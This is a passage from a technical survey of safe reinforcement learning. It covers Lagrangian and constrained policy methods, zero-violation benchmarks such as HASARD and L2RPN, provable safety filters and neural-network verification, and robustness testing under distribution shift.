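When the cost limit is zero, a Lagrangian method can never lower λ, the weight it puts on cost, because the average cost can't be negative. With PPO-Lagrangian's settings in CRAX, a total cost of 5 over 1,000 steps lowers λ by 0.06 if the limit is 25, but raises it by 0.015 if the limit is zero.

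An untrained robot hits many hazards, which raises λ. The penalty therefore stays high for the rest of training, even after the robot has learned to steer. If λ starts low and rises slowly, the policy may still be unsafe when training ends. Both failures appear in the Point Goal results. PPO-Lagrangian had violations in more than half its episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian had fewer violations but earned almost no reward.

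CPO has a different problem, which is that it ignores reward and cuts cost as much as it can whenever it finds no policy within reach that meets the limit. This happens often when the limit is zero and the task is hard. Wagner and colleagues show the danger with a small example that amounts to a robot choosing whether to enter a corridor. Inside, one action is risky and another is safe and earns reward. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action, but the quickest way to cut cost is to enter less often, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter.

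At each step, SB-TRPO calculates the largest cut in cost that a small update could achieve, requires only a fraction of it (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. On Car Circle, its updates mostly pointed 60 to 70 degrees away from the direction that would raise reward fastest. The updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at around 90 degrees or more, so they left reward unchanged or reduced it.

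### Ending the episode at the first violation

The Safety-Gymnasium experiments applied a stricter standard, but their episodes still ran to the end. Another approach is to change the task so that a violation has immediate consequences. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the Doom video game engine, in which the policy sees only first-person images. Each task has a cost budget by default, but in the hard-constraint mode a violation either ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. For example, touching lava is fatal, and a robot that picks up more weapons than it can carry loses them all.

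The table gives average rewards over five seeds at the easiest level.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, budget | PPO-Lagrangian, hard | Plain PPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden (deliver weapons without overloading) | 7.5 | 0.01 | 14.0 |
| Volcanic Venture (collect items, avoid lava) | 42.4 | 1.15 | 15.5 |
| Remedy Rush (collect health items, avoid harmful ones) | 36.4 | 0.01 | 18.1 |
| Collateral Damage (shoot targets, spare neutral figures) | 29.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
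| Precipice Plunge (descend a cave without a long fall) | 147 | 194 | 38 |
| Detonator's Dilemma (explode barrels, harm nobody) | 21.5 | 0.03 | 3.7 |

On five tasks, PPO-Lagrangian learned to do almost nothing. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalties for exploring. Early in training, nearly every attempt to earn reward leads to a violation, and the learner stops exploring before it has found a safe way to succeed. They suggest starting with a generous limit on violations and shrinking it to zero, but did not test this.

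Precipice Plunge was the exception, since PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward there than it did with a budget. Its average cost of 0.65 suggests that it fell in roughly one episode out of 15, because plain PPO, whose episodes ended after the first leap, had an average cost of exactly 10. Tomilin and colleagues, however, write that PPO-Lagrangian reached the bottom without falling once.

Plain PPO also did surprisingly well on Armament Burden. It received no cost signal, but it learned to avoid the heavy weapons because overloading made it lose everything it carried, so violations no longer increased its reward. Each overload has a cost of 10 in this mode, so PPO's average cost of 0.70 corresponds to about one overload in 14 episodes.

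### Survival in place of a budget

A softer version of the same idea lets the episode continue but discounts whatever the policy earns after a violation. This is the approach of *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Milosevic, Franz and colleagues. At each step the method computes a notional probability of survival from the cost c:

α = exp(−k c)

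Here k sets how much a violation reduces reward. The reward at step t is multiplied by all the values of α up to and including that step. With k = 0.2, one step with a cost of 1 multiplies that step's reward and all later reward by 0.82, and ten such steps multiply later reward by 0.14. The constraint requires the overall probability of survival, measured at a random stopping time, to be at least a chosen level. Survival here is a mathematical device, and its probability does not measure the chance that a real machine breaks.

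This objective can rank policies very differently from a cost budget. Drone policies A and B both have an average cost of 20, but A has violations in every episode and B has them in only 5% of episodes. With k = 0.2 and no discounting, the probability of surviving a whole episode is about 2% for A and 95% for B.

Conversely, the measure barely reflects how much cost builds up after a failure. B's survival probability would hardly change if its bad episodes had a cost of 4,000 instead of 400, because those episodes already count as failures. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival probability can stay fixed while expected cost grows without limit.

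The two kinds of constraint are equivalent when the cost accumulated up to the random stopping time follows an exponential distribution. A limit of d on expected discounted cost then corresponds to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + kd), which is one in six for k = 0.2 and d = 25. On Safety-Gymnasium, the policies for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots came closest to this case. The Car Button task did not fit it, and versions with a fixed k either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of their reward on that task. On Point Goal, one version met the limit of 25 after three million steps with an average cost of 23.3, but the spread between seeds was 11.4, so some runs probably exceeded the limit.

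The main application is simulated human walking, with limits on speed, joint torque and the force of each footfall. On a body model with 90 muscles, the method reached its most realistic gait after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an existing method, and the two gaits matched human data about equally well. Exceeding a limit here means the gait is deteriorating, so the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophic failures. Milosevic and colleagues state that their method discourages unsafe actions but does not forbid them, and that anyone who needs a hard guarantee should use a safety filter with it or instead of it.

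### Blackouts on a simulated power grid

The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, organised by RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid, test controllers on a simulated grid. The controller acts every five minutes, mainly by switching lines and changing how they connect at substations. In the 2020 competition, a scenario lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) gives the rule that a run ends as soon as any consumer loses supply, which is also a failure on a real grid.

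A blackout can start with one overloaded line. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power* (2021) gives an example in which the simulator takes an overloaded line out of service and the recalculated flows overload three more. When those go out of service too, the whole grid fails.

The first competition, in 2019, used a scoring rule with the same form as safe reward. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), a controller scored zero for any scenario that ended in a blackout and otherwise received the sum of its scores at each step. The final ranking was based on ten secret scenarios, which are enough to rank teams but too few to distinguish a controller that fails in one scenario out of a hundred from one that never fails.

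The organisers made the task harder over time. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the grid had 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes an edition with an opponent that simulates contingencies the grid must withstand and a human operator whose attention is limited. The controller could not act on the same piece of equipment more than once in 15 minutes.

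The competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Sources name different winners for 2023, possibly because they refer to different contests or rankings. TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), the programme of a session in Delft that September, lists the teams BYZ-UCSC, ACT SMART and HybridAgent in first, second and third place. The software company Artelys claims in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its own agent came top of the 2023 leaderboard. A survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cites a blog post in whose title La Javaness also claims to have the winning agent. A first place does not show how many scenarios the winner completed without a blackout. More recently, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark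 in which several controllers share the grid.

### Does zero-violation scoring reward doing nothing?

A parked robot that starts clear of hazards would score 100% if judged on safety probability alone. The algorithms in the experiments by Wagner and colleagues tended toward similarly safe but unproductive behaviour. In videos of Car Circle, CPO and C-TRPO moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, where there was little reward and little danger.

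A low safe reward reveals such policies. CPO and SB-TRPO both had a safety probability of 99% on Car Circle, but CPO's safe reward was 0.96 and SB-TRPO's was 7.5. On Point Goal, a parked robot would earn a safe reward of about zero, since the reward comes from moving towards goals and reaching them. Four of the ten baselines scored clearly below that and three scored close to it. A parked robot would have beaten those four on both measures, so it would be a useful control in such experiments.

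But safe reward also has faults. It sets the return of an episode with a violation to zero, which raises the score if the return was negative. On Point Goal, CPO's return was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3. More seriously, the only penalty for a violation is the loss of that episode's return. FOCOPS had the highest safe reward on Point Goal, at 2.2, although 66% of its episodes had violations. Wagner and colleagues avoid naming it the best by considering only methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, but that threshold is far too low when a violation could be catastrophic.

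One remedy is to subtract a penalty F for each episode with a violation. SB-TRPO's score on Point Goal would then be 1.6 − 0.32F, which falls below the parked robot's score of zero once F exceeds 5. That threshold is about the return of two clean episodes, since SB-TRPO earned about 2.4 in an average one. The other ten algorithms all reach zero at a smaller penalty. If a collision is worse than losing the return of two clean episodes, the robot should therefore stay parked, because none of the available policies is safe enough to use.

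Doing nothing on a power grid can be unsafe. In the worked example of a cascade, the grid blacks out if the controller does nothing, but a suitable switching action prevents the blackout. Still, a good controller also has to stay idle at the right times. One entry in the 2019 competition acted only when the load on a line passed a warning threshold, and according to *Learning to Run Power Networks*, all later solutions used the same mechanism.

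## Methods that come with a proof, and what is left to test

The algorithms compared so far learn about safety from the cost signal, and on the harder tasks none of them eliminated violations. Other methods use a model of the system to prove that a hard constraint will hold, whatever the policy has learned. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues searched the literature for methods that guarantee safety during both training and deployment, and 47 of 620 papers qualified.

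These methods use a safety filter to keep the system inside a set of states from which it can always stay safe.

### How the proof works

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². From a speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 m at its current speed. The safe set therefore contains every combination of distance x and speed v for which

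x ≥ v² / 10

A vehicle 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision, so this state is outside the set. Control engineers call a set control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one action keeps the system in it.

The filter checks a proposed action by calculating the state it leads to. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 s and the vehicle is 10.6 m from the wall. If the policy proposes to hold the speed at 10 m/s, the vehicle will be 9.6 m away at the next step and will need 10 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action. If the policy proposes full braking, the vehicle will be about 9.6 m away at 9.5 m/s and will need only 9.0 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action.

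The proof is by induction. The vehicle starts in the safe set, and every action that passes the filter leads to another state in the set, so the vehicle stays in the set throughout the episode. The argument does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee covers an untrained network that acts at random as well as a trained one. This is why such methods can be safe during training.

With disturbances, an action can lead to many states, and the filter has to check all of them. Calculating exactly which states are reachable is usually too hard, so designers use a larger set that is easier to compute and certain to contain them. The filter may then reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the model is right. Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if its predictions include everything relevant to safety that the real system can do. They write that provably safe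 RL is not applicable without a conformant model.

### When the brakes are weaker than assumed

At 10 m/s, the filter forces full braking when the vehicle is 10 m from the wall. The next table shows what happens from that point if the real vehicle differs from the model.

| Real vehicle | Speed at the wall | Distance it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s², no delay (as assumed) | 0 | 10 m |
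| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 4.5 m/s | 12.5 m |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s | 3.2 m/s | 11 m |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s | 5.3 m/s | 13.5 m |

In each of these cases, the proof is still valid for the vehicle it assumes, which brakes at 5 m/s² without delay.

Small errors in the model can also have large effects. If the brakes are weaker than assumed by a fraction e, the vehicle hits the wall at √e times its original speed. With brakes 20% too weak, it hits at 45% of that speed, and with brakes 1% too weak, it still hits at 10%, or 1 m/s. A filter that lets the policy use the whole safe set has no margin for such errors unless the designer builds one into the model.

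### Four kinds of filter

#### Shields from formal logic

To build a shield, the designer writes the constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the vehicle does not enter the junction until the light is green". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and works out which actions could lead to a violation. In one of the earliest shields (Alshiekh et al., 2018), the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that is safe.

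The guarantee assumes that a finite model captures everything relevant to safety. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method suits only small problems. Dividing the vehicle's distance into 100 intervals and its speed into 20 gives 2,000 states, and adding a second vehicle with the same divisions gives four million.

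Other researchers use theorem proving, which can handle continuous motion without dividing it into intervals. Fulton and Platzer applied it to adaptive cruise control in 2018. Their method includes a monitor that can detect when an assumption has failed by comparing the system's recent behaviour with the model. The 2018 guarantee holds only if the initial model is correct. A 2019 version accepts several candidate models and requires at least one to be correct at all times.

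#### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can reach. The Hamilton–Jacobi form assumes worst-case disturbances and finds the largest set of states from which the controller can always prevent failure. A filter based on that set intervenes only when necessary to prevent failure. The designer needs a model of the dynamics and a bound on the disturbances.

The standard calculation uses a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at six continuous state variables. Set-based methods avoid the grid by calculating a geometric shape that encloses all the reachable states. They can handle larger systems, but a loose enclosure makes the filter reject more actions that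 are safe.

#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The usual form assumes that the action a enters the dynamics linearly, so the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a. The filter accepts an action only if

∇h(s) · ( f(s) + g(s)a ) ≥ −α( h(s) )

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly when the system is far from the boundary, but not to fall at the boundary. Some works, including *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define the safe set by h ≤ 0, which reverses the signs.

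For the vehicle, one can use h = x − v²/10 and α(h) = h. The inequality limits the acceleration to 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 m from the wall, but it must not accelerate at 20 m. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 15 m, and at the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. This filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently than one that waits for the boundary.

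The guarantee requires an accurate model, a valid barrier function, and actuators strong enough to satisfy the inequality everywhere in the safe set. A valid barrier function is difficult to find, especially when obstacles move. The inequality is written for continuous time, but a digital controller acts in discrete steps. The review gives a discrete-time version, which in the sign convention used here is h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) for some η between 0 and 1.

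#### Predictive filters

At every step, a predictive filter searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. The plan must satisfy the constraints throughout and end in a terminal set, where the system can stay safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, the terminal set could be any position in front of the wall at zero speed. If the filter finds a plan, it executes the first action. If it finds none, it continues with the plan from the previous step, which still ends in the terminal set.

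This guarantee requires a plan to exist at the start, and either an accurate model or a robust version of the method with a bound on disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues note that for fast systems the robust version is often limited to linear dynamics, and that moving obstacles are hard to include. For example, a vehicle stopped in front of a wall is safe, but one stopped on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

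### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

The filter also needs a rule for what to do about an unsafe action. The three common rules have different effects when the vehicle is 10.6 m from the wall and the policy proposes to hold its speed:

- Action replacement substitutes another safe action, either a random one or the command of a backup controller. The backup controller here would brake at 5 m/s².
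- Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, which is to brake at about 2 m/s².
- Action masking restricts the policy's choice beforehand, so it can only choose to brake at between 2 and 5 m/s².

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three rules in simulation, on balancing an inverted pendulum and on stabilising a quadrotor against random disturbances. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. All three rules used the same safe set. The team combined each rule with five RL algorithms and trained each combination with ten seeds.

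None of the filtered controllers violated a constraint, while the unfiltered ones still did after learning converged. On the quadrotor, action replacement had the highest average reward of the three rules. It also changed fewer of the policy's actions than projection did.

Without a penalty for interventions, the learner earns the same reward whether it proposes a safe action or the filter substitutes one, so it has little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward at each intervention led both replacement and projection to earn more and need fewer interventions. Both then exceeded the average reward of the unfiltered controllers.

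The other two rules had practical problems. In theory, projection always has a solution, but small numerical errors sometimes kept the software from finding one, so it needed a backup. For continuous actions, the team's form of masking requires the range of safe actions to have the same centre as the full range. If the vehicle's acceleration can be anything from −5 to 5 m/s² but only −5 to −2 is safe, no range centred on zero fits within the safe one, so masking would leave the vehicle without any action.

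The absence of violations is good evidence that the team implemented the filters correctly, but not that the assumptions hold, because the team drew the disturbances from the same bounded set it had used to calculate the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results are likely to transfer to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex machine with a simple model plus a disturbance term and can check that this model accounts for the machine's recorded behaviour. But such a check covers only the recorded conditions, so brake tests on dry roads could confirm a model that fails on ice.

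### Does a filter limit what the policy can earn?

A perfect filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually earn, as Oh and colleagues prove, although many researchers believe that a hard constraint during training makes the final policy worse. Filters can cause chattering, where the policy keeps proposing an unsafe action and the filter keeps overriding it.

A perfect filter always outputs an action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set, and it leaves every such action unchanged. The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment and has three parts:

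1. The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever policy the algorithm tries.
2. An RL algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, if its usual conditions still hold there.
3. If a policy's expected return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy with the same filter is within ε of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

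The third part follows from the definition of a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The actions that reach the system are then exactly the safe ones, so the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return of any safe policy. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

To be perfect, the filter needs the largest safe set, every possible outcome of each action, and dynamics that do not change over time. An imperfect filter can still be safe. If the vehicle's filter is designed for braking at 4 m/s² when the brakes can achieve 5 m/s², it prevents every collision but starts braking 2.5 m too early. The policy then loses any reward available in those 2.5 m, and the third part of the theorem no longer applies.

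#### Tests on Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In Goal, the robot had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside the wall. The robot has between 40 and 72 sensor readings, far too many for an exact calculation of the safe set. The team therefore used RL to train a backup policy that avoids failure, together with a network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these:

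- The value-based filter uses the network's estimate to decide whether to intervene.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and allows the action only if the simulated robot comes safely to a stop.

Over five seeds, the rollout-based filter had no violations on either task during training. The value-based filter had some, because its network made errors, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. The final return with either filter was at least as high as with either baseline.

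The experiments support the first part of the theorem, with two qualifications. First, the rollout-based guarantee requires the simulated future to match the real one, which is much easier to arrange when the robot is also simulated. Second, the count of zero violations covers only the task policy. The backup policy had already trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for Circle. A physical robot would also need protection during those two million steps, or a good simulator to run them in.

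The evidence for the third part is weaker. Nobody knows the return of the best safe policy on these tasks, so the team could only compare the filtered policies with other algorithms. On Circle, the rollout-based filter also led to a much higher return than the value-based one, whereas the returns would have been equal if both filters had been perfect and both policies had fully converged.

### Guarantees while the model is still being learned

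All these filters need a trustworthy model from the start. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola, Lee and colleagues, presents an algorithm that starts with a rough model and improves it during training. The algorithm's guarantee is weaker because it holds with a stated probability and covers only expected cost.

The algorithm represents its uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for each prediction. Before training, it draws M complete versions of the dynamics from this range. In each episode it then takes these steps:

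1. It narrows each version to fit the data collected so far.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is below the limit, less a safety margin, in all M versions.
3. It also requires the policy to visit situations where the model is still uncertain, so that each episode provides useful data.
4. It runs the policy on the real system and updates the model. When no safe policy would be informative enough, exploration stops.

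If at least one of the M versions is close to the real dynamics, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality. The theorem's main task is to calculate how many versions are enough. For a failure probability δ, the condition is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp( −n ( B²/2 + φ(ζ) ) )

Here n is the number of state variables, B is a known bound on the error of the initial model, and ζ is how close one version has to be. The function φ is never negative and grows as ζ shrinks. With four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm would need about 8,900 versions even if φ were zero.

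In practice φ would be far from zero, because the theorem requires ζ to be very small. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the initial safe policy has an expected cost 10 below the limit. Then ζ must be less than 0.00000005. Vignola and colleagues describe the required number of versions as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer were enough in practice. They used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes, to match the amount of computation used by an earlier method.

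The theorem also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that at least one policy is safe under every model that fits the initial knowledge. Normally distributed noise has no upper bound, so there is always some chance of a disturbance large enough to make the system fail, and a hard guarantee is generally impossible in this setting.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within its cost limits throughout training. A version that used only the average prediction exceeded them on both tasks. This is good evidence that accounting for the model's uncertainty makes learning safer. However, these experiments used a sampling scheme that the theorem does not cover, and the planner penalised violations instead of ruling them out. In a side experiment, the scheme that the theorem does cover also had no violations. Five seeds per result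 are too few to test the guaranteed 90% probability of safety at δ = 0.05, since five runs that were each safe with exactly that probability would all be safe 59% of the time.

For larger systems, the team replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and tested the result on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact. After initial training on 25,000 recorded steps from a cautious policy, the car drove 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its average cost stayed within the limit while its reward improved. Vignola and colleagues state that this version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it.

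### Verifying a trained network: ARCH-COMP

One can also try to prove that a particular trained network is safe without a filter. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification software, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. The software receives a model of the system, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement, such as staying out of an unsafe region for a given time.

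A typical tool first calculates a set that contains every command the network could give from the starting states. It then calculates a set that contains every state these commands could lead to, and repeats both steps from those states until the end of the period being checked. If none of the state sets overlaps the unsafe region, the network is safe for that model and that period. If there is an overlap, the network may be unsafe, or the calculated sets may be too large. Each step adds some excess to the sets, so long periods are harder to verify.

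In one of the benchmarks, TORA, the network has to steady a cart on a spring by turning a weight mounted on the cart. According to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), verification results improved on the previous year's, and some tools became up to ten times faster, including JuliaReach and NNV on TORA. The 2025 competition applied five tools to 12 benchmarks. The 2026 competition also had 12 benchmarks, but four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach).

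These benchmarks are small compared with many intended uses of safe RL. TORA has only four state variables: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the weight. A policy that acts on camera images has thousands of inputs, and verifying it would also require a model of how each state of the world appears to the camera.

The proof also applies only to the specific network that was verified, so even slight retraining requires a new verification. A filter's proof does not depend on the policy, so it remains valid after retraining, but the filter has to run on the machine and finish its calculations on time.

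### What is left to test

A proof replaces some tests but leaves four things to test: whether its assumptions hold, whether the software correctly implements the proven method, how often the filter intervenes, and how much it reduces performance.

Testers can often check a proof's assumptions without any learning. For the vehicle, they would measure its braking with worn pads, a full load and a wet road, and time the delay between command and response. They should then weaken the brakes in steps beyond the assumed limit and record the speed of each collision. Later tests of a shield for diabetes treatment and of a barrier-function method on a humanoid robot similarly go outside the conditions of the proof. The definition of safety also needs checking. Krasowski and colleagues point out that designers often settle for a weaker standard, under which an unavoidable collision caused by somebody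 else does not count as a violation. A driverless car could fully meet that standard and still be in several crashes.

**Implementation.** The guarantee should hold for any policy, including one that always accelerates towards the wall or one trained to cause collisions. These policies test the filter better than a well-trained one, which has learned to keep its distance and hardly uses the filter. They are also good for finding cases where the software fails to find a solution or takes too long. If the filter's answer arrives 0.1 s late, the effect is the same as a 0.1 s delay in the brakes, and the vehicle hits the wall at 3.2 m/s.

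**Interventions.** Of two policies with no violations, one can depend on the filter much more than the other. Suppose one starts full braking on its own 15 m from a wall, and the other drives on until the filter intervenes at 10 m. Both are safe if the brakes work as assumed. If the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², the first policy still stops with 2.5 m to spare, while the second hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. This is a good reason to penalise interventions during training, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend. The method of Oh and colleagues has no such penalty. Their theorem shows that a policy can earn the best possible return without one, but that policy may depend on the filter all the time.

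**Performance.** How much a filter reduces performance depends largely on how cautious its model is. If the vehicle's filter plans for brakes of 4 m/s² and slows it at that rate, each stop takes a quarter of a second longer, a delay worth accepting to avoid a collision at 4.5 m/s. In other tasks a filter may reduce performance much more. The review of Lyapunov and barrier functions lists deadlock as an open problem for barrier-function filters. A deadlocked robot obeys its constraint but never finishes its task. Tests should therefore report how often the filtered system completes its task. They should also compare the learned policy with a simple hand-written controller behind the same filter. Since the filter provides the safety in both cases, this comparison shows whether learning improves performance.

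## Tests that change the physics, the sensors or the population

A test under distribution shift runs a system in conditions that differ from those of its training or safety proof. For example, a tester might make a vehicle's brakes weaker than its safety filter assumes. Simulators suit such tests because the tester can change one quantity by a known amount and keep everything else the same. On a real machine, several conditions usually change together, and nobody knows exactly by how much.

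### How to alter a simulator by measured amounts

A tester can change what the sensors report, how the motors carry out a command, or how the physics engine calculates the robot's movement. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a library and benchmark for robust RL, which trains policies to keep working when conditions change. The table shows some of the benchmark's changes to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that receives a command every 8 ms.

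| What changes | How the simulator changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Multiplies its normal value | 60% to 140% of normal |
| Actuator strength | Multiplies the force of the motors | 80% of normal |
| Sensors | Adds a random error to each reading | Standard deviation equal to 10% of that reading's usual spread |
| Delay | Stores each command and executes it later | One step (8 ms) late |
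| Outside force | Pushes the robot's body | 60 N for about 0.1 s, every 2 s |

The timing of a change matters as well as its size. A guarantee that assumes motor strength is unknown but constant covers an episode in which the motors have 80% of their normal strength throughout. It does not cover one in which they weaken gradually from 100% to 80%, even though the motors are never weaker than 80% in either episode.

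Sensor noise that varies independently at each step is easier to handle than a constant offset of the same size, because averaging ten readings cuts the noise to about a third but leaves the offset unchanged.

If a controller treats people, the tester can change the simulated patient's parameters, such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin. The controller may not be able to observe all of them.

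### Violation curves

A violation curve shows how often a policy breaks its constraint as a change grows. Suppose a tester reduces a drone's maximum thrust in steps and records the share of episodes with at least one violation for two controllers, X and Y:

| Loss of thrust | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Controller Y | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% |

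Controllers X and Y both have an average violation rate of 10%, so they would tie on that measure alone. The curves show that X is safe up to a loss of 20% and then fails abruptly, while Y is never fully safe but gets worse slowly.

Suppose both controllers are guaranteed to have no violations when the loss of thrust is at most 20%. Y's violations within that range contradict its guarantee, but X's 45% violation rate at a 40% loss does not contradict X's. An operator still needs to know about X's violation rate, since a damaged propeller could cause a loss of more than 20%.

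The boundary of this range is easy to get wrong when several quantities change at once. A guarantee might cover a thrust loss of up to 20% and, separately, a payload that adds up to 20% to the drone's weight. If both happen together at their limits, the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio falls to two thirds of normal, the same as losing 33% of its thrust at normal weight. A test that changes one quantity at a time would miss this case, so the tester has to check whether the guarantee covers combinations and, if it does, test them.

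The range of physics used in training also differs from the range assumed by a proof. Many robust methods vary the physics at random during training, but this does not guarantee safety for every value in the training range. A violation inside that range shows that the policy has not learned to handle those conditions, but it contradicts a safety guarantee only if one was claimed there.

With too few episodes per point, the curve can stay at zero after the true violation rate has risen. If the true rate is 10%, for example, there is a 12% chance of seeing no violations in 20 episodes.

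### Real-World RL and safe-control-gym

Google's Real-World RL suite, from 2020, was an early attempt to combine constraints with measured changes. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reports that the suite includes robots such as a humanoid and a cart-pole, and can perturb their actions, observations and physical parameters. Chen and colleagues add that the suite covers delays and combinations of changes. Safety Gym, by contrast, mainly varies the starting layout.

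However, the Real-World RL suite does not give the controller a mathematical model of the robot. Many methods from control engineering need one, so they are difficult to compare with RL on the suite. Yuan and colleagues designed safe-control-gym to make such comparisons possible. It simulates a cart-pole, which is a cart that has to balance a pole, and two simplified quadrotors, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. The task is either to hold a position or to follow a path.

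The suite supplies each system's equations of motion. A conventional controller can use them to plan its actions, while a standard RL algorithm can ignore them and learn by trial and error. Both kinds of controller receive the same score for accuracy and face constraints of the form

c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 at every step i

where x is the state and u is the control input, such as motor thrust. This is a hard constraint on each step, unlike the budgets in Safety Gym. The user can place limits on the state, the input or both.

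The tester can also make the supplied model wrong by changing the simulated robot's mass or its other inertial properties. For the quadrotor that moves only up and down, the equation is

acceleration = T/m − g

where T is thrust, m is mass and g is gravity. To hover, the controller sets T = mg. If the real drone is 10% heavier than the model, this thrust leaves it accelerating downwards at about 0.9 m/s². Without any correction, it falls 45 cm in the first second. At 20% heavier, it falls 82 cm. A controller that measures its height and adjusts the thrust would do much better, and a test with different masses shows how much better.

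Yuan and colleagues chose systems simple enough that the results are easy to interpret. The suite can also add noise, steps or brief impulses to commands and measurements, and apply outside forces that imitate wind. This makes it useful for checking a proof, since the tester knows both the assumed model and its exact error. But the most complex of the three systems has only six state variables, so good results on the suite are weak evidence about a humanoid robot.

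### RobustRLlib's comparison of 17 algorithms

Later benchmarks cover more algorithms and more kinds of change. Robust-Gymnasium, from 2025, alters observations, actions, physics and reward signals. According to the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it evaluated four robust algorithms and did not test delays. RobustRLlib has 17 robust algorithms (two of them safe RL algorithms) and six standard ones as a baseline.

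The team trained most of the algorithms under normal conditions, froze the policies and then tested them under changed ones. There were 273 settings:

- 220 change one quantity at a time, on tasks that include walking, manipulation, navigation and driving.
- 44 compare different kinds of change on Hopper.
- Nine make up a further set that includes combinations of changes.

Most results are averages over five seeds, with 20 episodes per seed in each setting. Because the tasks have different rewards, Chen and colleagues convert each average return R into a score:

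score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R_min and R_max are fixed reference returns for the task, such as those of a random policy and an expert.

The team grouped the 220 single changes into four levels of severity. The robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones at every level, but their average advantage fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the changes became more severe.

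These results measure return rather than violations, so a 20-point loss could mean that a robot is walking more slowly or that it is falling over. The size of the change at a given level also varies by task. At the mildest level, Hopper's motors are 10% weaker or stronger than normal, while the arm in a reaching task has only 40% of its normal strength. An average over tasks can therefore show that performance declines, but not how large a change any one robot can tolerate.

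#### Does the intended shift predict where a method does best?

Each robust method is designed for a particular kind of shift. DR-SAC randomly varies the simulator's physics during training, so it should perform well when the physics changes. ATLA-SA-PPO trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, so it should perform well when sensors are faulty.

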